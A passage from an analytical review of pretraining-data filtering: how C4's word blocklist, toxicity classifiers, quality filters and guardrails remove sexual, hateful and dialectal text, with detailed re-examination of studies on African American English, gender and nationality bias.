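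The passages come from at most about 4% of the documents. C4's rule could remove more, because it would also delete documents with matches in shorter paragraphs, which Wuhrmann and colleagues ignored. The list was useful to them because it finds descriptions of sexual offenses, so using it as a filter would remove some of the rulings that punish those offenses.

### The recommendation against blocklists

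Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web text. They argue that many listed words have uncertain meanings, and that deleting text by and about minorities causes an allocational harm, meaning that it distributes a benefit unfairly. The benefit is technology, such as search and machine translation, that works well for those minorities. They also ask the makers of web corpora to document what their filters exclude as well as what they keep.

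There is also a good case for using the word list. The sexual clusters account for about 8.9 million of the removed pages. If those pages are as long as the average removed page, they contain about 13 billion tokens, or 7% of C4.EN.NOBLOCKLIST. Some of the other clusters were hate speech. In the hand check, most of the pages were offensive or sexual, even though the researchers had picked two words where they had reason to expect mistakes. Orr calls it essential to filter Common Crawl before training a model on it, because the archive is known to contain pornography and abuse.

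The list also seems to have removed most of the pornography from C4. When Tokpanov and colleagues applied their sexual keywords to RefinedWeb, whose builders had not filtered page text with a word list, they removed 2.5 million of 968 million documents. The same filters removed 2,530 of 365 million documents from C4.EN, a rate several hundred times lower. Part of the difference is automatic, since any keyword that is also on the Shutterstock list had already disappeared from C4. Pornographic pages with no words from either list would not appear in either count.

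Neither side's evidence settles whether a corpus builder should use a one-match rule, because there are other ways to remove pornography. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), a study of library filters, found that stricter settings blocked much more health information but only slightly more pornography. If the same is true of training data, a more lenient filter could keep many of the medical pages while letting through only slightly more pornography.

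Figures from an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl suggest that a rule removing only pages with many sexual phrases would spare most pages that contain any. *What's in the Box?* (2021) reports that 2.36% of pages in the sample contained at least one sexual phrase, but only 0.73% contained ten or more. The study also ranked pages by how well a language model trained on high-quality text could predict them. In the best-ranked third, 1.81% of pages contained at least one sexual phrase and 0.08% contained ten or more. Keeping only that third therefore removed most of the heavily sexual pages without a word list, but it also discarded two thirds of the corpus and missed much of the hate speech.

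Some corpus builders have filtered pages by web address instead. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a filter based on about 3.7 million adult addresses from a blocklist that schools use. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) cites Dodge and colleagues' findings on legal and medical text as a reason for not applying a word list to page text. Its builders banned 4.6 million domains and scored other addresses by the words in them. This method keeps both a hospital's page about sexually transmitted infections and a pornographic story on a general blogging site if their addresses look ordinary.

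## Comparing C4 with and without the word list: dialect

Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word list removed 42% of the pages they classed as African American English (AAE), but only 6.2% of the pages they classed as White-aligned English. AAE is a variety of English that many African Americans speak, with its own grammatical rules. For example, "He be walking to school" means that he regularly walks to school, and "She fun" leaves out the "is" that other varieties require.

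| Dialect assigned to the page | Removed by the list | Share of C4.EN |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The word list was almost seven times as likely to remove a page in African American English (AAE) as a page in White-aligned English. Most of the removed pages were still White-aligned because nearly all of C4 is, and fewer than one in 100 of the removed pages were AAE.

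The four removal rates are slightly inconsistent with the published document counts. Weighted by the size of each group, the rates give an overall removal rate of 6.3%, while the counts give more than 7%. If all the removals that the rates don't account for were White-aligned pages, the list would have been about six times as likely to remove an AAE page as a White-aligned one, rather than seven times.

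### How the dialect classifier works

Dodge and colleagues identified the dialect of pages with a classifier that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, built from tweets and census data. Blodgett and colleagues trained it without any tweets labeled as AAE. They took tweets from 2013 that carried the sender's coordinates and looked up the census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, where each tweet came from. The census gives the percentages of residents there who are white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They averaged these percentages over all of a user's tweets to roughly estimate the user's background. After dropping retweets, tweets with links and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, they had 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

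They then fitted a topic model, which treats each text as a mixture of several vocabularies, or topics. This one has four topics, one for each census group, and each topic is a list of words with their probabilities. The fitting program goes through the tweets and assigns every word to a topic at random, with the chance of topic k proportional to

p(word | k) × (nₖ + απₖ) / (n + α)

Here p(word | k) is the current estimate of how common the word is in topic k, n is the number of other words in the tweet, nₖ is the number of those words currently assigned to topic k, and πₖ is group k's share of the user's neighborhood. The constant α, which the researchers set to 10, controls how much the neighborhood counts.

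Suppose a tweet has eight other words, four assigned to the Black topic and four to the white topic, and the user's neighborhood is 80% Black and 20% white. The fraction is (4 + 8) / 18, or 0.67, for the Black topic and (4 + 2) / 18, or 0.33, for the white topic. A word twice as common in the white topic as in the Black topic is then equally likely to be assigned to either. The program made 300 passes through the tweets, updating the word probabilities as it went.

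A new text has no location, so the program gives all four groups the same starting weight and relies on the words. The probability that a text is AAE is in effect the share of its words that the model assigns to the Black topic. Dodge and colleagues labeled each page with its most probable dialect.

The classifier did well on tweets. Blodgett and colleagues found that 30 of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as "sumn" for "something", were at least as common in the Black topic as in the others. Three grammatical constructions, including the "be" in "he be walking", were 9 to 14 times as frequent in tweets by users with mostly AAE vocabulary as in tweets by White-aligned users.

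### Why it may fail on web pages

Researchers have mostly used the classifier on tweets, as in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021). The tweets that Blodgett and colleagues sampled averaged 9.4 tokens, while a page in C4.EN averages about 430 and is usually more formal.

The model also counts single words without regard to their order. It can't detect a dropped copula, for instance, because there is no word to count. It can only detect other words that AAE speakers tend to use, so a slang term or a rapper's name may count as evidence of AAE regardless of who wrote the page.

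All four categories are American, but much of C4 is not. Dodge and colleagues estimate that only 51.3% of its pages were on servers in the United States, and the site that contributed the most tokens was Google's patent search, which includes machine translations of foreign patents. A British recipe or a translated Japanese patent still goes into one of the four categories. The 97.8% figure therefore doesn't mean that white Americans wrote nearly all of C4, because most ordinary written English seems to be labeled "White-aligned" whoever wrote it.

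The 32% removal rate for Hispanic-aligned English is less reliable than the rate for AAE. Blodgett and colleagues were unsure what their model had learned about Hispanic and Asian users and left both groups out of their main comparisons. The Asian topic included Spanish and other foreign words and correlated only weakly with the census (0.29, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for the other topics). It is labeled "other" in the C4 results.

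The classifier may also label some pages AAE because of the same word that gets them removed, which would inflate the 42%. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used the classifier to separate users with mostly AAE vocabulary from users with mostly White-aligned vocabulary. A respelled racial slur, which many Black Americans have reclaimed, appeared in about 2.25% of the first group's tweets and 0.15% of the second's. For "bitch" the figures were 1.7% and 0.5%. Both words are on the Shutterstock list. The slur was 15 times as common in the first group's tweets, which makes it strong evidence for the classifier. Deleting the listed words from every page before running the classifier would show how much they inflate the 42%, but nobody appears to have published this test.

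### A recount with human readers

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with the same classifier. They found 447,032 AAE documents in C4 without the word list and 280,604 with it, so the list removed 166,428, or 37%. They don't explain why this is lower than the 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported, but it is still six times the rate for White-aligned pages in that earlier count. Because both teams used the same classifier, the recount is not evidence that the classifier labels dialect correctly.

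Longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word, but length probably does not explain the gap. In a sample from RedPajama-v2, another corpus based on Common Crawl, Deas and colleagues found that AAE documents had an average length of 510, compared with 785 for White-aligned ones. If C4 is similar, length alone would have made the list remove White-aligned pages more often.

Deas and colleagues also checked the classifier's labels with three native speakers of AAE who had studied linguistics or computational linguistics. These annotators judged 1,054 of the documents that the classifier had labeled AAE, looking for features or terms associated with AAE.

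| Classifier's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Share with AAE features, according to annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

About 42% of the documents in the table would contain AAE. The classifier was wrong most often when it was most confident. Many of the documents it misclassified were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. These lists may score so high because they have few ordinary words to dilute the ones that the classifier associates with AAE. Other misclassified documents were in different varieties of English, such as Hawai'i Creole.

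The table covers only about 60,000 documents. For at least three quarters of the documents labeled AAE, AAE was the most likely of the four categories but had a probability below 0.5. The annotators' sample included none of these documents, so the accuracy of most of the AAE labels is unknown.

A text without visible AAE features may still come from an AAE speaker. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026), a linguist checked 100 short excerpts from interviews with AAE speakers for five well-known grammatical features and found none of the five in 37 excerpts.

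Mislabeled documents distort the removal rate only if they are more common among the removed documents than among those that stayed, or the reverse. Let a be the share of the removed documents that really contain AAE, and b the same share for the documents that stayed. The removal rate for real AAE is then

166,428a / (166,428a + 280,604b)

If a and b are equal, the rate is 37%, however inaccurate the labels are. With b at 40%, the rate rises to 43% if a is 50% and falls to 31% if a is 30%. Deas and colleagues' annotators found AAE more often in the removed documents, so correcting the labels would probably raise the rate. However, the annotators may have counted some words on the list as AAE terms.

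The formula also leaves out any AAE that the classifier labeled White-aligned. About 380 million pages had that label before the list was applied. If one in 1,000 of them were AAE, the formula would miss 380,000 AAE pages, nearly as many as the classifier found. Those missed pages would probably have fewer distinctive words and perhaps less swearing, so the removal rate for all written AAE could be well below 37%.

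### Grammar and song lyrics

The word list contains no grammatical constructions, so grammar offers a partial check on how listed words affect the labels. Deas and colleagues used a second classifier, CGEdit, to detect 17 features of AAE grammar in the AAE documents from both versions of C4. All 17 were less frequent in the version with the word list. The dropped copula was the most frequent feature without the list but ranked much lower with it. They suggest that the filter may affect AAE speakers differently depending on region and class, since some features are more typical of Southern or working-class speakers.

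The drop in all 17 features suggests that the list removed the documents with the most AAE grammar. Document length could also explain the drop, because the researchers measured the share of documents that contain each feature, and a long document is more likely to contain both a dropped copula and a listed word. Counting features per 1,000 words would distinguish between the two explanations.

CGEdit also makes mistakes. De Timmerman and colleagues tested it on their interview excerpts, where its F1 score averaged 0.73 across five features. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 1. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, run with its reasoning mode on, scored 0.91. Running such a model several times per feature on every document would be expensive, but running it on a few thousand documents from each version of C4 would be enough for a better estimate.

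Some of the AAE in C4 comes from hip-hop lyrics. Deas and colleagues searched a large lyrics collection for eight-token sequences from the AAE documents. Nearly 15% of these documents had a match in C4 without the word list, and 12% had one in C4 with it. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because the collection is incomplete and websites often censor or respell lyrics. But some matches may be accidental, because eight tokens can be an ordinary phrase that also occurs in a song.

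If these percentages apply to the full counts, the list removed about half of the documents that matched lyrics and 35% of the others. Lyrics therefore explain little of the difference between AAE and White-aligned pages, unless the search missed a great many lyrics.

Deas and colleagues consider heavy reliance on lyrics a problem in itself, because rap lyrics differ from the way people talk to a chatbot. The training text doesn't indicate which passages are lyrics.

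### How AAE speakers judged the text that remained

The annotators thought that 51% of the C4.EN documents in which they found AAE features were unlikely to have been written by a native AAE speaker. Most of these did not seem to have been written by a person. The rest included forum posts with exaggerated AAE and social media posts in which companies used AAE phrases to sell things. Such judgments can be wrong. In an earlier study, annotators judged 21% of AAE texts by human writers to be unnatural or probably not written by a human.

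They then rated whether each text would be appropriate for a language model to produce, and whether it reinforced stereotypes of AAE or its speakers. They judged 28.9% of the AAE texts in C4.EN inappropriate and 24.5% to reinforce stereotypes. Both figures were higher without the word list, so the list removed some text that AAE speakers objected to. Much of the inappropriate text that remained contained respelled or asterisked versions of listed words, which exact matching misses.

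These two ratings are much less reliable than the others. Deas and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With the four-point ratings reduced to yes or no, kappa was 0.747 for the presence of AAE features and 0.619 for whether a native speaker wrote the text, but only 0.188 for appropriateness and −0.021 for stereotyping. The last two scores are imprecise because each pair of annotators had only about 14 texts in common on those questions. The researchers deliberately didn't define appropriateness or stereotyping in detail because they wanted the annotators' own views. The 28.9% and 24.5% are averages of three people's differing opinions, and another three could easily produce different numbers.

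### How little AAE there was before the list

Deas and colleagues ran the dialect classifier on 12 corpora. Four were too large to analyze in full, so the researchers used samples. The table shows some of the results.

| Corpus | AAE documents per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 180 |
| Dolma | 120 |
| RefinedWeb | 120 |
| C4 without the word list | 110 |
| The Pile | 80 |
| C4 with the word list | 80 |
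| OpenWebText | 30 |
| FineWeb (sample) | 30 |
| RedPajama | 7 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.9 |

Apart from FineWeb-Edu, the share of AAE documents ranges from 0.007% to 0.18% across the corpora. The researchers included FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because its builders kept only educational text. The RedPajama figure looks too low, because RedPajama was built partly from C4, and C4 alone has more than four times as many AAE documents as Deas and colleagues counted in all of RedPajama.

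No word list was applied to RefinedWeb's page text, and its share of AAE is almost the same as that of C4 without the list. This suggests that a cleaned web crawl contains a little over 0.1% AAE without a word list, at least according to this classifier.

C4's word list lowered the share of African American English (AAE) in the corpus from 0.11% to 0.08%. If the list had removed AAE documents at the same 6.2% rate as White-aligned English documents, about 419,000 would have stayed instead of 280,604. That is a substantial loss for anyone who wants a model to learn AAE from C4. But even with those extra documents, AAE would make up only 0.11% of the corpus, so dropping the list alone would still leave very little AAE. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may affect how much AAE a corpus contains more than filters do.

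C4's other cleaning rules may also cause part of the shortage, since the rules about punctuation and minimum length probably remove many lyrics and casual conversations. Language detection may also contribute. Blodgett and colleagues found that a popular detector, langid.py, classed 13.2% of AAE tweets as not English, compared with 7.6% of White-aligned tweets. They read 300 tweets that various detectors had rejected, and only three were clearly in another language. C4's builders used a different detector, and longer texts are easier to identify, so the error rate on web pages could be much lower. Comparing C4.EN.NOCLEAN with C4.EN.NOBLOCKLIST would show how much AAE the rules about punctuation, length and duplicates removed, but not the effect of language detection, which Dodge and colleagues applied to all three versions.

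### Other varieties of English

No comparable removal rates seem to exist for Indian, Nigerian, Jamaican or other varieties of English, and results for AAE may not carry over to them. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested safety filters for image generators on harmless prompts that a language model had rewritten in five varieties. Compared with standard American English, one filter flagged far more prompts in Chicano English and AAE, about the same number in Indian English, and fewer in Jamaican English.

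In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as different spellings of the same word, and counted them in six corpora. American forms made up 75% of the spellings and 67% of the vocabulary choices in C4.EN, compared with 77% and 68% in RefinedWeb, which didn't use C4's word list. The similarity suggests that the list had little effect on the balance between American and British English, although the two corpora also differ in other ways. Running the same count on C4 without the list would test this directly.

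The imbalance between countries starts with the pages that get crawled. Dodge and colleagues estimate that C4.EN has 3.4% as many pages hosted in India as in the United States, and 0.03% as many hosted in Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites use servers abroad, so these figures understate how much Indians and Nigerians wrote. Ugwuanyi (2026) argues in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* that large web corpora also favor formal English.

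### Newer automated filters

Many corpus builders now use trained models instead of word lists, and these may also favor some dialects. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters: language detectors, toxicity classifiers, and quality filters, some of which use a large language model to rate the text. From RedPajama-v2 they took the documents with an AAE probability of at least 0.8 and an equal number with a White-aligned probability of at least 0.8, which they call White Mainstream English. On a common scale, 13 of the 16 filters gave White Mainstream English a higher average score, which makes them more likely to keep it. Two of the three exceptions were filters that use Wikipedia as a model of good text.

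An average score can't tell us the removal rate, because that also depends on the corpus builder's cutoff. The choice of documents is a bigger problem. In C4, annotators found AAE features in fewer than a third of the documents given an AAE probability of 0.8 or more. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" documents in the test were not AAE, and a filter that gave low scores to lists of rappers' names was working as intended.

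Deas and colleagues ran a second test on texts more reliably linked to AAE: 11,787 passages from interviews with AAE speakers, 10,000 hip-hop and rap songs, and 50,000 tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the interviews than the songs or the tweets. The filters therefore don't reject every form of AAE, although such interview transcripts are rare on the web. The test included no interviews, songs or tweets in White Mainstream English for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of dialect from the effect of lyrics or short posts.

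## Running several filters over the same web pages

The two public versions of C4 show what one word list removed, but not whether another filter would have done better on the same pages. Two studies have tested this by running several filters over one collection of web text. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters by how often each removed a mention of a well-known person. Stranisci and colleagues then compared four filters with three safety classifiers that screen chatbot conversations, and had two people check some of the results.

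### Mentions of well-known people

Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot. They used a program to find people's names on these pages and kept those that matched an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. From Wikidata they took each person's gender and origin, and they classed origin as Western or post-colonial. The post-colonial group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The samples averaged 128,025 mentions of these people, and two thirds of the mentions were of Western men.

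The comparison included two word lists, the Shutterstock list and a version of Hatebase, which covers hate speech. It also included three toxicity classifiers (Perspective API, profanity-check and the one built for the Dolma corpus) and two quality filters. One quality filter was trained to keep pages resembling Wikipedia, and the other to keep pages resembling OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The table gives the share of mentions that each filter removed.

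| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Dolma classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Perspective API | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Quality filter (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
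| Quality filter (OpenWebText) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The Shutterstock list removed about six times as many mentions as the Dolma classifier, which removed more than the other two classifiers. In this test, a match removed only the sentence that contained it. C4's rule deletes the whole page, so it would have removed a larger share of mentions. The quality filters also removed whole pages, so their figures are hard to compare with the rest.

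Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that word lists and toxicity classifiers worsen the underrepresentation of women. The Shutterstock list has only a small effect on the overall balance, lowering women's share of mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%. The quality filters change the share more, raising it to 22.1% with the Wikipedia version and 24.7% with the OpenWebText version.

Part of the gap between women and men comes from material the list was meant to remove. In the mentions of Western women that the word lists and classifiers flagged, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not in their top five in the unfiltered samples. But a sentence about a pornographic actor may come from a news report or an obituary, and the study doesn't separate such sentences from pornography.

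The list's most frequent match was "dick", followed by "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence in the test names a person, and Dick is also a man's first name, so some of the matches are probably harmless sentences about people such as former American vice president Dick Cheney. Stranisci and Hardmeier don't discuss this or give a count for each word, so readers can't tell how many matches are names. If many are, they raise the figures for men and narrow the gap between women and men. The Hatebase list has a similar problem, since its five most frequent matches include the ordinary phrases "married to" and "of white".

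A classifier would have removed much less text than the word list, but it would not have closed the gap between mentions of Western women and Western men. The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women 1.8 times as often as mentions of Western men, the Dolma classifier 3 times as often, and profanity-check 4 times as often. Perspective API showed almost no gap, but it flagged only 459 sentences, too few to measure a small gap.

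The classifiers often disagreed about which sentences to remove. Profanity-check flagged 2,155 sentences and the Dolma classifier 2,649, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier did. The two totals are similar, so a difference in strictness can't explain the disagreement. Their training data may explain some of it. *Dolma* (2024) trained its classifier on forum comments with labels such as "insult", "threat" and "obscene", and such comments are very different from most web pages.

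The quality filters removed the most text but kept most of the sentences that the word lists and classifiers had flagged. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones (the paper's text gives 93.5%). The OpenWebText version kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences were therefore more likely to be kept than average, possibly because many of them come from news articles and biographies, while pages that score low on quality are often product listings or menus.

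*What's in the Box?* (2021) ranked web pages by how well a language model could predict them, then compared how much hate speech the rankings contained. One trained detector, DELIMIT, flagged 5.77% of pages in the most predictable third and 5.66% in the least predictable third. Another, HateSonar, flagged 3.47% and 5.09%, respectively. Fluent writing can be hateful, so filtering for fluency is a poor way to remove hate speech.

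All the figures for named people leave out private individuals, who have no Wikidata entry, and people a page mentions only as members of a group, such as "transgender women".

### Why the second study's percentages are much higher

In the second study, Stranisci and colleagues searched about 103,000 pages from the same Common Crawl snapshot for names and also for words that refer to genders and nationalities, so they included mentions of groups that don't name anyone. The Shutterstock list removed 61.4% of the sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. These rates are far higher than in the earlier study, where the same list removed about 4% of the mentions of women and 2.2% of the mentions of men.

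The difference comes mainly from what each study divides by. Stranisci and Hardmeier divided by all mentions of the people they had identified, while Stranisci and colleagues divided by only the sentences that at least one of their four filters had flagged. If the list flags a share s of a group's sentences and at least one filter flags a share u, the first method gives s and the second gives s/u.

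Suppose a sample has 10,000 sentences about women. The list flags 400 of them, and the other filters flag 250 more. The list then flags 4% of the sentences (s), all the filters together flag 6.5% (u), and the list flags 62% of the sentences that any filter flags (s/u). If the list also flags 220 of 10,000 sentences about men, and the other filters flag 245 more, then s is 2.2% and s/u is 47%. These invented counts are close to the results of both studies, so the two sets of percentages don't contradict each other.

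In this example, the list is 1.8 times as likely to flag a sentence about a woman as one about a man, but the second method gives a ratio of 1.3. That method can exaggerate differences between other groups, so the reported rates for transgender and cisgender people are not enough to work out how much more text about transgender people the list would remove from a corpus.

The four filters' published rates also add up to less than 100% for three of the four groups below. They should add up to at least 100% for every group if each sentence in the set was flagged by at least one filter.

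| Sentences that mention | Shutterstock | Hatebase | Dolma classifier | HateBERT | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3% | 6.0% | 23.5% | 0.1% | 76.9% |
| Women | 61.4% | 6.0% | 25.5% | 0.2% | 93.1% |
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 5.7% | 23.0% | 0.1% | 77.3% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 100.9% |

HateBERT is a language model given further training on posts from banned Reddit communities. By these rates, at least 23% of the sentences about men were not flagged by any filter, although the paper describes the set as containing only flagged sentences. Perhaps the researchers used a stricter cutoff for the Dolma classifier when they calculated the rates than when they chose the sentences.

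The missing sentences matter because they are unevenly spread across groups. If the filters never flagged the same sentence, leaving out the unflagged ones would raise the Shutterstock list's rate to 61.5% for men and 66% for women, shrinking the gap from 14 percentage points to less than 5. The gap between transgender and cisgender people would shrink from 28 points to about 14. Overlap between the filters would change these numbers, but the paper does not give enough detail to calculate by how much.

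The paper doesn't give the number of sentences behind the 99.3% for Central Americans, but there must have been roughly 440 or more for Hatebase to have flagged 0.2% of the sentences and HateBERT 0.4%. With that many, chance is an unlikely explanation if the sentences come from many different pages, but most may come from a few sites with repeated wording.

Results from two of the safety classifiers support this explanation. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of the same sentences and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7%, although neither is a word list. The sentences may come from a group of pornographic or escort sites that name nationalities on many of their pages. Counting the separate websites they came from would show whether they do. For the other nine regions in the analysis, the Shutterstock list's rate ranges from 34.6% for Western Asia to 82.2% for Eastern Asia.

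### Agreement between the word list and newer safety classifiers

After a model is trained, safety classifiers such as Llama Guard, often called guardrails, check what a user types and what the model answers. Stranisci and colleagues ran three of them, including the academic model MD-Judge, on the web sentences to see whether they would flag the same text as the pretraining filters.

The percentage of sentences on which two filters agree is a poor measure when both flag very little. Two unrelated filters that each flag 2% of sentences will agree about 96% of the time, because both let nearly everything through. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

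| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Shutterstock list and Llama Guard | 0.249 |
| Shutterstock list and MD-Judge | 0.498 |
| Shutterstock list and Qwen3Guard | 0.504 |
| Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard | 0.301 |
| Llama Guard and MD-Judge | 0.340 |
| MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard | 0.604 |

Qwen3Guard's results correlated more strongly with those of a list of about 400 words than with those of Llama Guard, a model of similar size. The other three filters' results correlated only weakly with those of all the guardrails. Stranisci and colleagues see the correlation with the word list as a fault in the guardrails, which they think depend too much on the words in blocklists.

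The result could equally count in the list's favor. Sentences with explicit words are often sexual, and Qwen3Guard has a category for sexual content, so a good guardrail and a crude list would agree on many of them. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing which flagged sentences are harmful. The kappas would also differ on ordinary web text, because sentences that a filter had flagged made up about a quarter of the set and are much rarer on the web.

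All three guardrails flagged sentences about women more often than sentences about men. Llama Guard, for example, flagged 30.1% of the sentences about women and 19.4% of those about men. This is weak evidence of bias because the researchers selected many of the sentences for containing a word from the Shutterstock list. If the selected sentences about women are more often pornographic than those about men, an unbiased guardrail would also flag them more often.

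### What two readers would have kept

The two linguistics students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guardrails flagged. If these percentages held for the whole set, which is doubtful for several reasons, about nine in ten of the filters' removals would be mistakes.

Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many disputed cases among the 500 sentences that the students judged, so the share the students would keep may not match the share for all flagged sentences. Suppose the systems agree on 80% of all flagged sentences, and the students would keep half of those and 95% of the disputed ones. The students would then keep 59% of all flagged sentences, but about 90% of a sample in which 90% of the sentences were disputed. Weighting each kind of sentence by how common it is in the full set would correct for this.

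The students also disagreed more than their 85% agreement suggests. Their kappa of 0.46 implies that they would have agreed on about 72% of the sentences by chance, since both wanted to keep most of them. If they were equally strict, each wanted to remove about 17% of the sentences, with 9% chosen by both and another 15% chosen by only one of them. In that case, they agreed on fewer than half of the sentences that either wanted to remove, and two other readers could have produced quite different results.

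Weighing the harm of deletion also made the students reluctant to remove some material that most corpus builders would not want. One student commented that removing a sentence advertising "call girls in Hyderabad" could make some sex workers feel unrepresented. The researchers sorted such comments into categories. The reason for keeping a sentence was the visibility of sex workers in 22 cases, and the reason for removing one was that it treated sex workers as commodities in 41 cases. The most common reason for keeping a sentence, given in 76 cases, was that it contained practical information.

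Some of the filters' mistakes are obvious, though. The Dolma classifier, for example, flagged a sentence explaining how doctors scrape rough skin off a wart to look for tiny blood clots. None of the other filters, including the Shutterstock list, flagged it.

A trained classifier can also have very low precision on web text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an audit of 975 documents that a safety classifier had rated as severely harmful. The audit confirmed 2.7% of them as severe and found 61% to be benign. Typical false positives included safety data sheets, source code, and records of who owns a web address. Of the documents the classifier had scored 4, 98% got a lower score in the audit. The audit covered only documents with high scores, so it does not measure how much harmful text the classifier missed.

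### Harmful text left after filtering

To find out what filters miss, Stranisci and colleagues ran the guardrails on 257,210 sentences that none of their four filters had flagged. Each guardrail marked between 3,921 and 10,800 of them (1.5% to 4.2%) as unsafe. Llama Guard and MD-Judge both marked an escort advertisement in which a woman offers "a very exclusive service" to a "courteous, respectful man", though it contains no explicit word.

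Many of the other cases were kinds of content the filters don't cover. About 69% of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy. But MD-Judge put 75% of its verdicts in a category for toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups, which three of the four filters are supposed to catch. These counts are a weak measure of what the filters missed, however, because the students would have kept 91.3% of the text the guardrails flagged.

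A second word list is a poor measure of the toxic text left in a corpus that has already been filtered with a similar list. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched ten corpora for a list of offensive terms and also ran a trained toxicity classifier on every sentence. In C4, only 0.01% of documents contained a listed term, but the classifier flagged at least one toxic sentence in 5.75%. In OSCAR, another corpus based on Common Crawl, 8.97% of documents contained a listed term and 9.58% had a sentence flagged by the classifier. The two corpora therefore differed much less on the classifier than on the list. C4's low score on the list is unsurprising, because its builders had already deleted pages with similar words.

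Even so, the 5.75% probably overstates the toxic text in C4. The study counted a document as toxic if it contained even one toxic sentence, so long documents were more likely to count, just as they are more likely to match a blocklist. In peS2o, a collection of academic papers, the classifier flagged 9.56% of documents as toxic and the list flagged 17%, the highest figure for any corpus. The median peS2o document has 4,582 tokens, compared with 227 in C4, so length is a more likely explanation for these rates than abusive writing.

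In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tried to separate harmful pages from pages that only discuss a harmful subject. Their "toxic" class covers pages that promote or contain harm, such as instructions for fraud. Their "topical" class covers news, education and advice on the same subjects, such as a guide to sexual health. They prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb (Hugging Face's 15-trillion-token corpus).

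| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all categories | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Toxic, sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic, hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Topical, all categories | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| Topical, sexual | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

If 2.1% of its pages are toxic, C4 still contains about 7.7 million toxic pages. The share of toxic sexual pages is much lower in C4 than in Common Crawl, but the share of pages promoting hate or violence is no lower. This would be expected from a blocklist made up overwhelmingly of sexual words.

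FineWeb appears not to exclude pages for hateful or sexual keywords, although Mendu and colleagues write that both it and C4 do. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes removing adult sites with a URL blocklist and then adopting most of C4's cleaning rules. Those rules cover features such as curly brackets and placeholder text, but do not include the word list. C4 and FineWeb therefore allow a rough comparison between a corpus filtered with a word list and one filtered without it.

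In that comparison, toxic sexual pages make up about half as large a share of C4 as of FineWeb, but pages that discuss sexual subjects without being harmful ("topical" pages) make up only about a third as large a share. For the other four categories of harm, the share of topical pages is 1.75 to 2.3 times as large in C4 as in Common Crawl, presumably because cleaning removes shopping pages and other text that doesn't discuss these subjects. The share of topical sexual pages did not rise. If it had risen like the others, it would be about 1% of C4 instead of 0.5%, so the word list may have removed around half of these pages.

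This estimate is very rough. The three samples contain different pages, and FineWeb draws on 96 snapshots of the web while C4 draws on one. The percentages are rounded to a tenth of a point, which matters for a figure as small as 0.5%. The labels are also imperfect. When Mendu and colleagues tested their prompt on 491 pages that two experts had labeled, it had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.79 for toxic pages. Harmful pages were much more common in that test than on the web, so the prompt's precision on ordinary pages could differ.

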